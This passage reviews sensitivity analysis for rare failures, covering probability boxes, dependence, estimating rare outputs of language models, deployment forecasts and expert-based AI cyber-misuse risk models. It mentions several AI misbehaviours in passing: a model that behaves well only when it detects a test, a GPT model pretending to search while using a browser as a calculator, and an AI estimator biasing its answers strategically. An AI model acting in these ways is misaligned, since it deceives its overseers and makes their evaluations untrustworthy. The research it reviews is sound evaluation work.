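S₁ = μ₂²σ₁² / (μ₂²σ₁² + μ₁²σ₂² + σ₁²σ₂²).

S₁ is 0 when μ₂ = 0 and reaches 0.8 when μ₁ = 0, μ₂ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.5, in which case S₂ is 0. By symmetry, both indices range from 0 to 0.8. Depending on the unknown means, either input can be the only one with any effect of its own, so the analyst cannot rank the inputs.

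For a version of the oscillator in which the force pushes mostly one way, the first-order indices of the safety margin were:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.308 | 0.459 |
| Duration of the push | 0.215 | 0.413 |
| Yield displacement | 0.220 | 0.307 |
| Stiffness of the main spring | 0.017 | 0.034 |

The force ranks just above the yield displacement, and both rank far above the spring, as does duration. The interval for duration overlaps those of the force and the displacement, and a linear approximation shows that its rank does change. If the average force is 1.2, the top of its allowed range, duration explains more of the variance than the force does. If the average force is 0.8, duration explains less than the yield displacement. Better measurements of the average force would therefore help settle the ranking.

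The ranking of two inputs can be certain even when the intervals for their indices overlap. Suppose Y is the sum of three independent inputs with variances 2, 1 and v, where v lies between 0 and 7. The first index ranges from 0.2 to 0.67 and the second from 0.1 to 0.33. These intervals overlap, but the first index is always twice the second because both depend on the same v. The analyst should therefore find the range of the difference between the two indices before concluding that their order is uncertain.

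### Sensitivity by narrowing

Another way to rank inputs is to replace one box with a single distribution or value and measure how much the output bounds shrink. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, call this "pinching". Their main measure is the area A between the two curves of the output box:

reduction = 1 − A(after narrowing) / A(before narrowing).

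They applied it to the stone facing of a sea dike, whose safety margin is

Z = ΔD − H tan α / (M cos α √s).

Here Δ and D are the relative density and thickness of the blocks, α is the slope, H is the wave height and s is the wave steepness. M is a factor that represents the analysts' doubts about the formula itself, with a value between 3.0 and 5.2. The first three also had only intervals. H and s varied randomly, with distribution parameters known only within intervals. The facing fails when Z is negative, and its probability depends heavily on how the analyst treats the intervals:

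| Treatment | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform distributions over the intervals, midpoints for the parameters of H and s | 0.000014 |
| Two-level simulation, uniform distributions over all eight unknowns | 0.00015 on average, at most 0.008 in 10,000 draws |
| Probability boxes, independent inputs | 0 to 0.044 |
| Probability boxes, no assumption about dependence | at most about 0.24 |

The upper limit of 0.044 is about 3,100 times the first estimate. Setting all eight unknowns to their least favourable values gives a failure probability of about 0.043, so the upper limit is not an artefact of the method.

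Narrowing each input in turn reduced the area of the output box as follows. The last column covers every value or distribution that the analyst could have narrowed the input to:

| Input | Reduction, central choice | Reduction, all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model factor M | 53% | 41–60% |
| Wave height H | 23% | 15–30% |
| Block thickness D | 10% | 9.2–11% |
| Slope α | 6.5% | 3.8–9.1% |
| Block density Δ | 5.5% | 4.7–5.7% |
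| Wave steepness s | 3.6% | 2.0–5.2% |

The first three inputs keep their order whatever the choice. The ranges for the other three overlap, so Ferson and Tucker do not rank them.

This area covers the whole distribution of the safety margin, and most of it has little to do with failure. The upper failure probability responds differently. If a study narrowed M to 4.1, the middle of its interval, the upper failure probability would fall from 0.043 to about 0.00006, but if the study narrowed M to 3.0, it would not fall at all. An analyst who cares about failure should therefore apply the method to the failure probability itself and report the result for several possible findings of such a study.

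The reductions for different inputs need not add up to 100%. If three inputs each lie between 0 and 2, their product lies between 0 and 8, and fixing any one of them at 1 halves that range. Each input therefore gets a reduction of 50%, and the same would be true with ten inputs. The area measures only lack of knowledge, so it does not behave like a variance. In one of Ferson and Tucker's examples, two inputs were added together, and one had a variance about 12 times that of the other. Narrowing either one reduced the area by 47%, because their boxes were equally wide.

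### Unknown dependence and common causes

Two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, and an accident needs both to fail. If they are independent, the probability is 1 in a million. If the analyst assumes nothing about dependence, the joint probability of two events with probabilities a and b satisfies

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b),

which here means anywhere from 0 to 1 in 1,000. The lower end requires that the safeguards never fail together, and the upper end that they always do. If the analyst is confident that one failure never makes the other less likely, the lower end rises to 1 in a million, but the upper end stays the same.

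Dependence matters much less if either failure alone would cause the accident, because the probability is then between 1 and 2 in 1,000 however the failures are related. So the assumption of independence needs the most scrutiny where a calculation multiplies small probabilities, as it does for redundant safeguards.

A common-cause failure is a single event, such as a flood or a shared software fault, that disables several parts at once. It differs from the earlier case of pumps with the same unknown failure rate, because it links the failures even when every rate is known exactly. Suppose 5% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that always disables both. The probability of an accident is then

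0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 5.1 in 100,000,

about 50 times the figure for independent safeguards. The common cause accounts for 98% of it. Doubling the common-cause share to 10% would almost double the result, while making one safeguard's separate failures 10% more likely would raise it by only 0.2%. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would leave the probability at about 5 in 100,000, although a calculation that assumed independence would put it at 1 in a billion. The share of failures with a common cause is therefore the input to study, even though an analysis that assumes independence does not contain it.

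Analysts can also narrow the range of possible dependence between inputs, as they would any other unknown. In Ferson and Tucker's example of adding two inputs together, assuming independence reduced the area of the output box by about 30%, almost as much as narrowing either input to a single distribution did.

### Whether bounds can guide a decision

Supporters of bounds argue that an analysis should not assume information that nobody has. Ferson and Tucker conclude that both single-distribution analyses of the dike understate the plausible risk. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, can reply that the upper limit requires eight unknowns to take their worst values at the same time. If the unknowns are independent and uniform, the chance that all eight fall in the worst tenth of their intervals is 1 in 100 million. But independence and uniformity are the assumptions in dispute,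 and one mistaken survey or one optimistic team could easily push several of the unknowns in the same direction.

Ferson and Tucker accept that a box often includes distributions an expert would call far-fetched, but they think this may matter little when the concern is extreme events. That defence is weak for free boxes because the far-fetched distributions can set the limits, as they did in the example with two tails.

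Bounds also depend on judgement, because someone must choose the ends of the intervals. Iskandar compared computer-assisted knee replacement with the conventional operation. With single distributions, the computer-assisted operation always had a positive net benefit. With boxes over the same ranges, a small part of the result was negative, and with ranges ten times as wide, the possible loss reached at least £600,000. An analyst who widens the intervals to be safe may get a result that excludes almost nothing.

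The Bayesians' strongest argument is that a decision needs a probability. Iskandar, who favours bounds, agrees that nobody can maximise expected value when the expected value is itself an interval, and offers four substitute rules. Take the earlier plant owner, who can upgrade for €200,000 a year or risk a release costing €10 billion. Suppose the annual probability of a release is known only to lie between 0.19 and 16.7 in 100,000. Accepting the plant as it is then has an expected cost between €19,000 and €1.67 million a year. The rules give these answers:

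- **Dominance** chooses an option only if it is better at both ends, so it gives no answer.
- **The pessimist's rule** compares the worst ends and chooses the upgrade.
- **The optimist's rule** compares the best ends and accepts the plant as it is.
- **The Hurwicz criterion** takes a weighted average of the two ends. It chooses the upgrade if the worst end gets a weight above 11%.

For this decision, choosing a Hurwicz weight is the same as choosing a single failure probability between the two limits. A Bayesian can fairly object that the owner has still chosen a probability, and with less thought than they would have given a direct estimate.

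The supporters' best reply is that many decisions never reach that point, because the choice is clear without further assumptions when the whole range lies on one side of the limit. If the upgrade cost €10 million a year, for instance, the owner should accept the plant anywhere in the range. Ferson and Tucker report that this happens surprisingly often, even when the inputs are very uncertain. When the range crosses the limit, a single distribution would still give an answer, but the owner might not notice that the answer came from the choice of distribution.

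The two approaches can also be combined. In *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, Tindemans and Strbac (2013) used probability boxes in a Bayesian method for rare events such as blackouts. The method assigns probabilities to the gaps between neighbouring measurements but makes no assumption about where in each gap the probability lies. If all n measurements are below the failure threshold and the prior counts as one extra measurement, the expected failure probability lies between 0 and 1/(n + 1). With 9,999 measurements the upper limit is 1 in 10,000, whereas the bootstrap would give zero with no uncertainty. The method avoids this false confidence, but it cannot show that a failure probability is as low as 1 in a million without about a million measurements.

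The bounds are worth calculating first, because they may settle the decision with little work. If they don't, the owner needs a failure probability averaged over what the experts don't know. The experts need only judge whether this average is above or below the break-even value, which is 2 in 100,000 for the €200,000 upgrade.

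## Estimating rare outputs of language models

Testing language models is the part of AI safety most like structural engineering. The analyst can run the model as often as the budget allows and can choose the distribution of test inputs instead of guessing it. The probability of a rare output is then an ordinary small failure probability.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a benchmark task. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, as a possible next token. In this task the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so each input has exactly one output. The analyst picks a target token and estimates the probability p that the model outputs it on a random input. The safety margin corresponds directly to how far the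 target's logit falls below the highest one.

Wu and Hilton used three small models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, and drew each token independently. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target outputs per distribution, with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 model runs. Even an output with probability 1 in 100,000 would appear only 0.66 times on average in that many random inputs.

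### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Two of the methods are importance samplers. The simpler one keeps the tokens independent but makes some of them more common. It draws token x at position i with probability proportional to

pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where pᵢ(x) is the original probability, sᵢ(x) is a gradient-based estimate of how much x raises the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. The other sampler weights whole inputs by exp(target logit/T) and explores them with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time. It can therefore find combinations, such as a target that wins only when the last two tokens are the same.

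Both samplers have to find inputs that produce the target, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, here the 512 internal numbers from which it calculates its logits:

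1. Record the activations for 65,536 random inputs, and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the shortest rescaled activation that makes the target win. If activations were normally distributed, this would be the design point of the first-order reliability method.
3. Split each recorded activation into its component in that direction and the remainder.
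4. Pair every component with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and count the share for which the target wins.

The last step assumes that the two parts are independent, although rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If both parts contribute equally, about 1/√p activations are enough, or 32,000 for a probability of 1 in a billion, but if only one part matters, the method is no better than plain Monte Carlo.

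Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first passed all estimates through a fitted formula that turned zeros into small positive numbers. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
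| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and the Markov-chain version worked best as the models grew. Even so, an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would have a loss of about 1.48.

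### Splitting in activation space

The fitted formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the benchmark without the formula. The two importance samplers then often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets because they had found no input that produced them.

Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. They rescale the recorded activations as before and model each coordinate as an independent t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. Each round keeps the 40% of 2,000 activations with the best margins, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves each copy 900 times by random steps that follow the fitted distribution. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The method never returns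 to the text, so it cannot fail for lack of a suitable input, but it takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as Wu and Hilton's extrapolation.

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero:

L = p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and the factor in front makes the loss for a given relative error about the same at every p. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimating. If ε is ignored, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96 when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. An optional factor gives more weight to the rarest targets.

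The choice of α also changes which estimate an analyst who is uncertain about p should report. If that uncertainty is lognormal, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the median of p when α is 1.5 and the mean when α is 2. When the standard deviation of ln p is 2.3, which corresponds to a factor of ten in p, the mean is 14 times the median. The earlier argument for using the mean when harm is proportional to probability is therefore also an argument for scoring with α = 2.

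The best method changed with α. These are the average losses:

| Layers | Extrapolation, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Extrapolation, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 860 | 4,500 |

Extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, which keeps its loss down when underestimates are penalized heavily. Splitting is more accurate for most targets, but its estimates for a few are far too low, and those few account for most of its average loss when α is 2. The two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model because of the hexadecimal strings, where splitting had a loss of 273, compared with an average of 19 on the other seven distributions.

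The importance samplers did much worse than both, with losses of 225 to 707 for α = 1.5 and at least 84,000 for α = 2. This reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking. Zeros now count in full, and Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug that had made extrapolation less accurate.

None of these methods is precise. A loss of 17 with α = 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 110 times too high or too low. Part of the measured error comes from the reference values. A target with probability 1 in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the targets by how often they had appeared. With α = 1.5, splitting was better in all three models for targets rarer than about 1 in 2 million. For more common targets, extrapolation was better in the two larger models.

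### The error from the fitted distribution

Splitting estimates the probability under the fitted t-distributions, which may have the wrong tails. Parulekar and Liu tested this on the two-layer model by changing the degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean heavier tails. For 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, they counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Fitted distribution | Share at least 1,000 times too low |
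|---|---|
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom (their default) | 8% |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The choice made little difference for the other two input distributions. Letting the coordinates take extreme values together also removed the one bad estimate behind the 8%, so assuming independence probably contributed to the error.

Repeating the analysis would not reveal such an error. Across five runs on the same target, the estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less, but the average error for a target could be a factor of 1,000. The Markov chain was probably not the cause, because its samples became nearly unrelated within a few dozen of the 900 moves. The sampler may also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

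### Test inputs and deployment inputs

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution of the test inputs. Suppose 99.99% of the inputs in deployment lead to failure once in a billion times, and the other 0.01% lead to failure once in 1,000. The overall failure probability is

0.9999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.0001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1 in 10 million. A billion queries would produce about 101 failures, 100 of them from the small group. Doubling the size of that group would raise the total to 201. A test set containing only ordinary inputs would lead the analyst to expect one failure.

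To see which unknown matters most, suppose the analyst knows the size of the dangerous group and the ordinary failure rate only to within a factor of 10 either way, and the dangerous group's failure rate to within a factor of 2. Varying one at a time gives:

| Unknown | Range | Expected failures per billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dangerous group | 0.001% to 0.1% | 11 to 1,001 |
| Failure rate in that group | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 | 51 to 201 |
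| Failure rate for ordinary inputs | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million | 100 to 110 |

The 1-in-a-billion rate is the hardest of these to estimate, but it has the least effect. Plain sampling can estimate the other two if the analyst can recognise dangerous inputs. A million logged inputs would give the size of the dangerous group to within about 10%, and 100,000 runs on inputs from the group would give its failure rate to the same precision. Estimating the total that precisely by sampling from all inputs at random would take about a billion runs. In practice, nobody may know that the group exists, but methods that search for failures can help to find it. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. This could expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, but the resulting probability would not be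 the failure rate in deployment.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the input distribution can matter for full-sized models. It uses subset simulation, which needs only the model's responses. Each 40-token prompt is determined by 200 random normal variables and a helper language model, whose internal representation of tokens affects which ones appear. In one test, failure meant a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The failure probability for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B was 0.55 when the model served as its own helper and 0.009 when a small Qwen model did, a difference of about 60 times.

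With the Qwen helper, failure probabilities ranged from 0.001 to 1 across ten openly available models, so a fixed distribution can still be useful for comparing models. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how often these failures happen in deployment. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts they sent to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the prompts differ greatly from ordinary requests.

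### Forecasts from smaller samples

Two groups at AI companies have tried to predict deployment failures directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a query's elicitation probability e, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A few queries with high e usually account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues convert each e to a score, −ln(−ln e), and assume that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

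For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln e falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, −ln e falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

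Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using queries that another model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They compared their method with a lognormal distribution fitted to the values of −ln e from all the test queries. Converted from logarithms into factors, the average errors were:

| Forecast | Straight line in the tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
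| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted response, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

The straight-line forecast underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, and the lognormal forecast did so 72% of the time. The choice of tail therefore matters as much here as it does for loads and strengths. The deployments in these tests were at most a few thousand times larger than the test samples, and Jones and colleagues assumed that both sets of queries came from the same distribution.

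*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations as the input distribution. The OpenAI team took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write another. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with those after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

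The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, or 2.44 when Williams and colleagues used an older public collection of conversations. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a kind of misbehaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. But the simulation did better for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

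Williams and colleagues then separated two causes of error by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. The change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5, compared with nearly 60 in the Nemotron example. The error was probably much smaller because both sets of conversations came from users of the same product a few months apart. This result is little evidence of how large the error would be with new kinds of users, or with attackers who change their methods when a model is released.

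The method is also limited to fairly common failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, as in the mixture above, has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but have not yet done so.

### Sensitivity indices for these estimates

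These studies change one assumption at a time, such as the fitted tail, the helper model or the source of the conversations, and none calculates a Sobol' index or any of the other sensitivity indices described earlier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful response to a fixed query by importance sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe. It reports that these estimates can reveal how sensitive a model is to changes in its input.

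Sensitivity indices would be easy to add to Wu and Hilton's benchmark, because its token positions are independent and the formula based on failure samples needs only the frequency of each token among failures, so there is no density to fit. Suppose the target output has a probability of 1 in a million, and every input that produces it ends with a token that ends only 1 in 1,000 inputs overall. The last position then has a first-order index of 0.001 and a target index of 0.999. The target index correctly reflects that the last token is almost decisive, while the first-order index is small only because the output is rare.

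For deployment, it would be more useful to rank the shares of different kinds of input and their failure rates, as in the mixture example. Conversation logs can supply those shares for existing users, but for a new product or a determined attacker, someone has to estimate them by judgement.

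## AI misuse models built on expert estimates

Analysts have few measurements of what attackers would do with AI, so models that depend on this mostly use expert estimates. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a detailed example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It describes nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur who redirects company payments to a leading state that steals weapons designs.

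Each model calculates expected annual damage in US dollars rather than a small probability. The models have no failure threshold, and in the one described most fully, attacks succeed more than a hundred times a year, so rare-event simulation is unnecessary. But the question of which inputs matter is the same as before, because the result is again a product of uncertain factors.

### From attack steps to annual damage

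Every model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

In the most detailed example, criminal groups of about ten people break into a small or medium-sized company through its website, copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives the attackers no real help. It has 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year, with a success probability of 0.064 and damage of $0.8 million per successful attack. This gives an expected 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year.

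The modellers calculate an attack's success probability from the steps it involves. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, groups these steps under 14 aims, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. The modellers keep the steps whose failure would stop the attack and multiply the probabilities that each succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The ransomware model has nine uncertain steps. The best guesses for their probabilities range from 0.5 for running malicious code to 0.9 for collecting the data, and the product of all nine is 0.064.

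The baseline values come from incident reports, surveys and security companies' statistics, which often disagree. For example, published figures for the mean ransom payment ranged from about $0.55 million to $3.9 million, partly because they covered different companies and periods. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed each model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review by falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, although deliberate errors may be easier to spot than genuine mistakes.

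### From benchmark scores to factor values

To estimate how AI changes the factors, the modellers use two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The modellers assign each factor one of the benchmarks. They then ask experts what value the factor would take if a given task were the hardest that an AI could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten, and the attackers had full access to that AI. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that relates AI capability to the factor's value. Analysts can reuse this curve when a new AI appears.

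Placing a real AI on this curve takes some guesswork. In the best BountyBench result the modellers knew of in October 2025, an agent solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 in difficulty, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and those from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so the modellers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The simulation includes no uncertainty about this level.

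Some factors are also only weakly related to their benchmark. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the modellers used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated values only in the ransomware model for smaller companies. Each expert made estimates alone, joined an online discussion led by experienced forecasters, and then estimated again. For every factor and task, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Letting experts choose their own interval is meant to reduce overconfidence. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 of these judgements per round,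 even though the modellers had left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

The other eight models use estimates from simulated experts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same kind of question in five roles, each with its own background and specialty. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The modellers fitted a distribution to each set of answers. For probabilities, they used beta distributions, which lie between 0 and 1. For quantities, such as the number of actors, they used PERT distributions, which are beta distributions rescaled to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. A PERT distribution with most likely value m has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. Each draw of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, samples a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together.

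For the ransomware model with AI as of October 2025, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts gave a 90% interval for expected annual damage of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200.

This range reflects uncertainty about the expected damage and leaves out year-to-year variation. The omission matters little for frequent attacks, because a count that averages 128 typically varies by only about 9% by chance, but it matters a great deal for rare ones. An expected damage of $10 million a year could mean frequent small losses or a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion attack, and the simulation would not distinguish them. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic year would require the two-level method described earlier, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension. They also expect their method to underestimate risk when damage has a fat tail, and recommend modelling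 such tails separately.

Only the ransomware model for smaller companies allows a comparison between human and simulated experts. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. Such errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates of actors, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the result would be too low by a factor of 37. The human estimates implied far larger increases in total damage from AI than the simulated ones did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

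The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because one AI played all five. They sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, although by definition the first AI could solve the easier tasks as well. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

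In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also object that simulated experts make the assessment circular. The AI supplying the estimates is of the same kind as the AI being assessed, and a more capable one might bias its answers strategically. They still see a use for simulated experts alongside human ones, because few people know both AI and a particular field of risk.

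### Two different questions about importance

Murray and colleagues report two sensitivity results that are easy to confuse. The first uses Shapley values on the log scale to divide the increase in expected damage among the factors. Because the model is a product, each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its mean without AI. If AI doubled the number of attempts and multiplied the success probability by 1.5, attempts would account for 63% of the log increase and success probability for 37%. Across the nine models, none of the four factors was consistently the largest contributor, and the number of attempts per actor never was.

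Murray and colleagues also studied uncertainty by calculating Borgonovo's delta for each factor in each model. This index compares the whole distribution of the output before and after learning an input. They found that no single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total damage, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. That doesn't quite follow, because one factor can contribute several times as much as another without explaining the whole distribution.

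The percentiles they published for the ransomware model allow a rough check. If each factor is approximately lognormal and the factors are independent, their shares of the log variance are:

| Factor | 90% range, AI of October 2025 | Share, AI of October 2025 | Share, AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.0044 to 0.15 | 45% | 33% |
| Number of actors | 3.7 to 58 | 27% | 31% |
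| Attempts per actor | 71 to 588 | 16% | 26% |
| Recovery cost, the larger part of the damage | $0.28 million to $1.8 million | 13% | 10% |

The approximation implies that the top of the 90% range for total damage is 200 times the bottom, which matches the simulation. Success contributes more than three times as much to the uncertainty as recovery cost in both columns, but no factor accounts for most of it.

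These shares come from simulated experts, and the ranking depends on whose uncertainty the analyst uses. The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task. If the log standard deviations of the three quantities were twice as large as in the table and the one for success stayed the same, the number of actors would account for 40% of the variance for the AI of October 2025. Success would account for 17% and fall from first place to last.

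The width of the intervals can make AI appear to reduce damage. In two of the nine models, expected damage was lower with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Some simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric intervals than the baseline, which lowers the mean. For example, a PERT distribution from $0.1 million to $5 million with a most likely value of $0.5 million has a mean of $1.18 million. With the same most likely value, narrowing the range to between $0.3 million and $0.9 million reduces the mean to $0.53 million.

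### Estimates with no population behind them

An engineer who is unsure about the mean strength of a type of beam can test more beams to failure, but nobody can collect such data on how many ransomware groups would exist if attackers had an AI of a given capability. Asking more experts would measure average expert opinion more precisely, but the experts may all be wrong in the same direction because they rely on the same public evidence.

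A first-order index measures the benefit of learning an input's true value. When no study could reveal that value, it is more useful to calculate what a feasible study would achieve. For example, if a controlled trial in which people attempt attack steps with and without AI halved the log standard deviation of the success probability, the ratio between the ends of the ransomware model's 90% range would fall from 200 to about 76. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to test parts of a risk model, because nobody can test the whole model against catastrophes that have not happened. SaferAI's modellers hope to register predictions before such trials, which would be a much stronger test than agreement among experts.

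The spread of an elicited input also combines each expert's own doubt with disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts' central estimates of the damage differ by a factor of 7.4, or 2 on the natural log scale, and each has a log standard deviation of 1. Half the variance on the log scale then comes from disagreement and half from the experts' own doubt. An ordinary sensitivity index for a factor does not separate the two, although reducing them takes different work. For example, SaferAI's experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some expected its skills to carry over, while others thought that payment depended mostly on company policy. Averaging the two views would give a number that neither side believes, but a discussion or a negotiation experiment might settle the disagreement.

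One remedy is to treat the choice of expert as an input whose first-order index gives the share of variance due to disagreement among the experts. The analyst can then rank the factors separately using each expert's estimates. If the same factor comes first for every expert, the ranking is much more convincing than one from the pooled distribution.

Pooling also makes the factors dependent. Suppose one expert is certain that there are 10 actors who make 100 attempts each, and another is certain that there are 40 who make 400 each. Learning either number would reveal which expert was right, and therefore the other number. Both first-order indices are then 1 and both total effects are 0, so the indices can't be used to tell which factor matters more. Drawing both factors from the same expert is still the right choice, because mixing the experts' answers would include combinations that neither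 expert considers possible and would lower the average number of attempts from 8,500 to 6,250.

### Capabilities that rise together

After picking an expert and a benchmark level, the simulation draws the factors independently. Jackson and colleagues consider this independence hard to justify, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the link between the success probability and the number of actors, although more people would presumably attempt an attack that was more likely to work. Fixing the benchmark level accounts for some of the dependence between the factors, but not for doubt about what that level means in practice.

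Even modest correlations have large effects. If every pair of factors in the ransomware model had a correlation of 0.25 on the log scale, the top of the 90% range would be nearly 1,000 times the bottom, up from 200 times, and the expected damage would be about 2.5 times as high. The factors' indices would also no longer be shares of the variance, as with the correlated inputs earlier. Estimating all the correlations is rarely practical, since ten factors have 45 pairs. An analyst can instead repeat the calculation with several plausible correlations, or use the bounds for unknown dependence described earlier.

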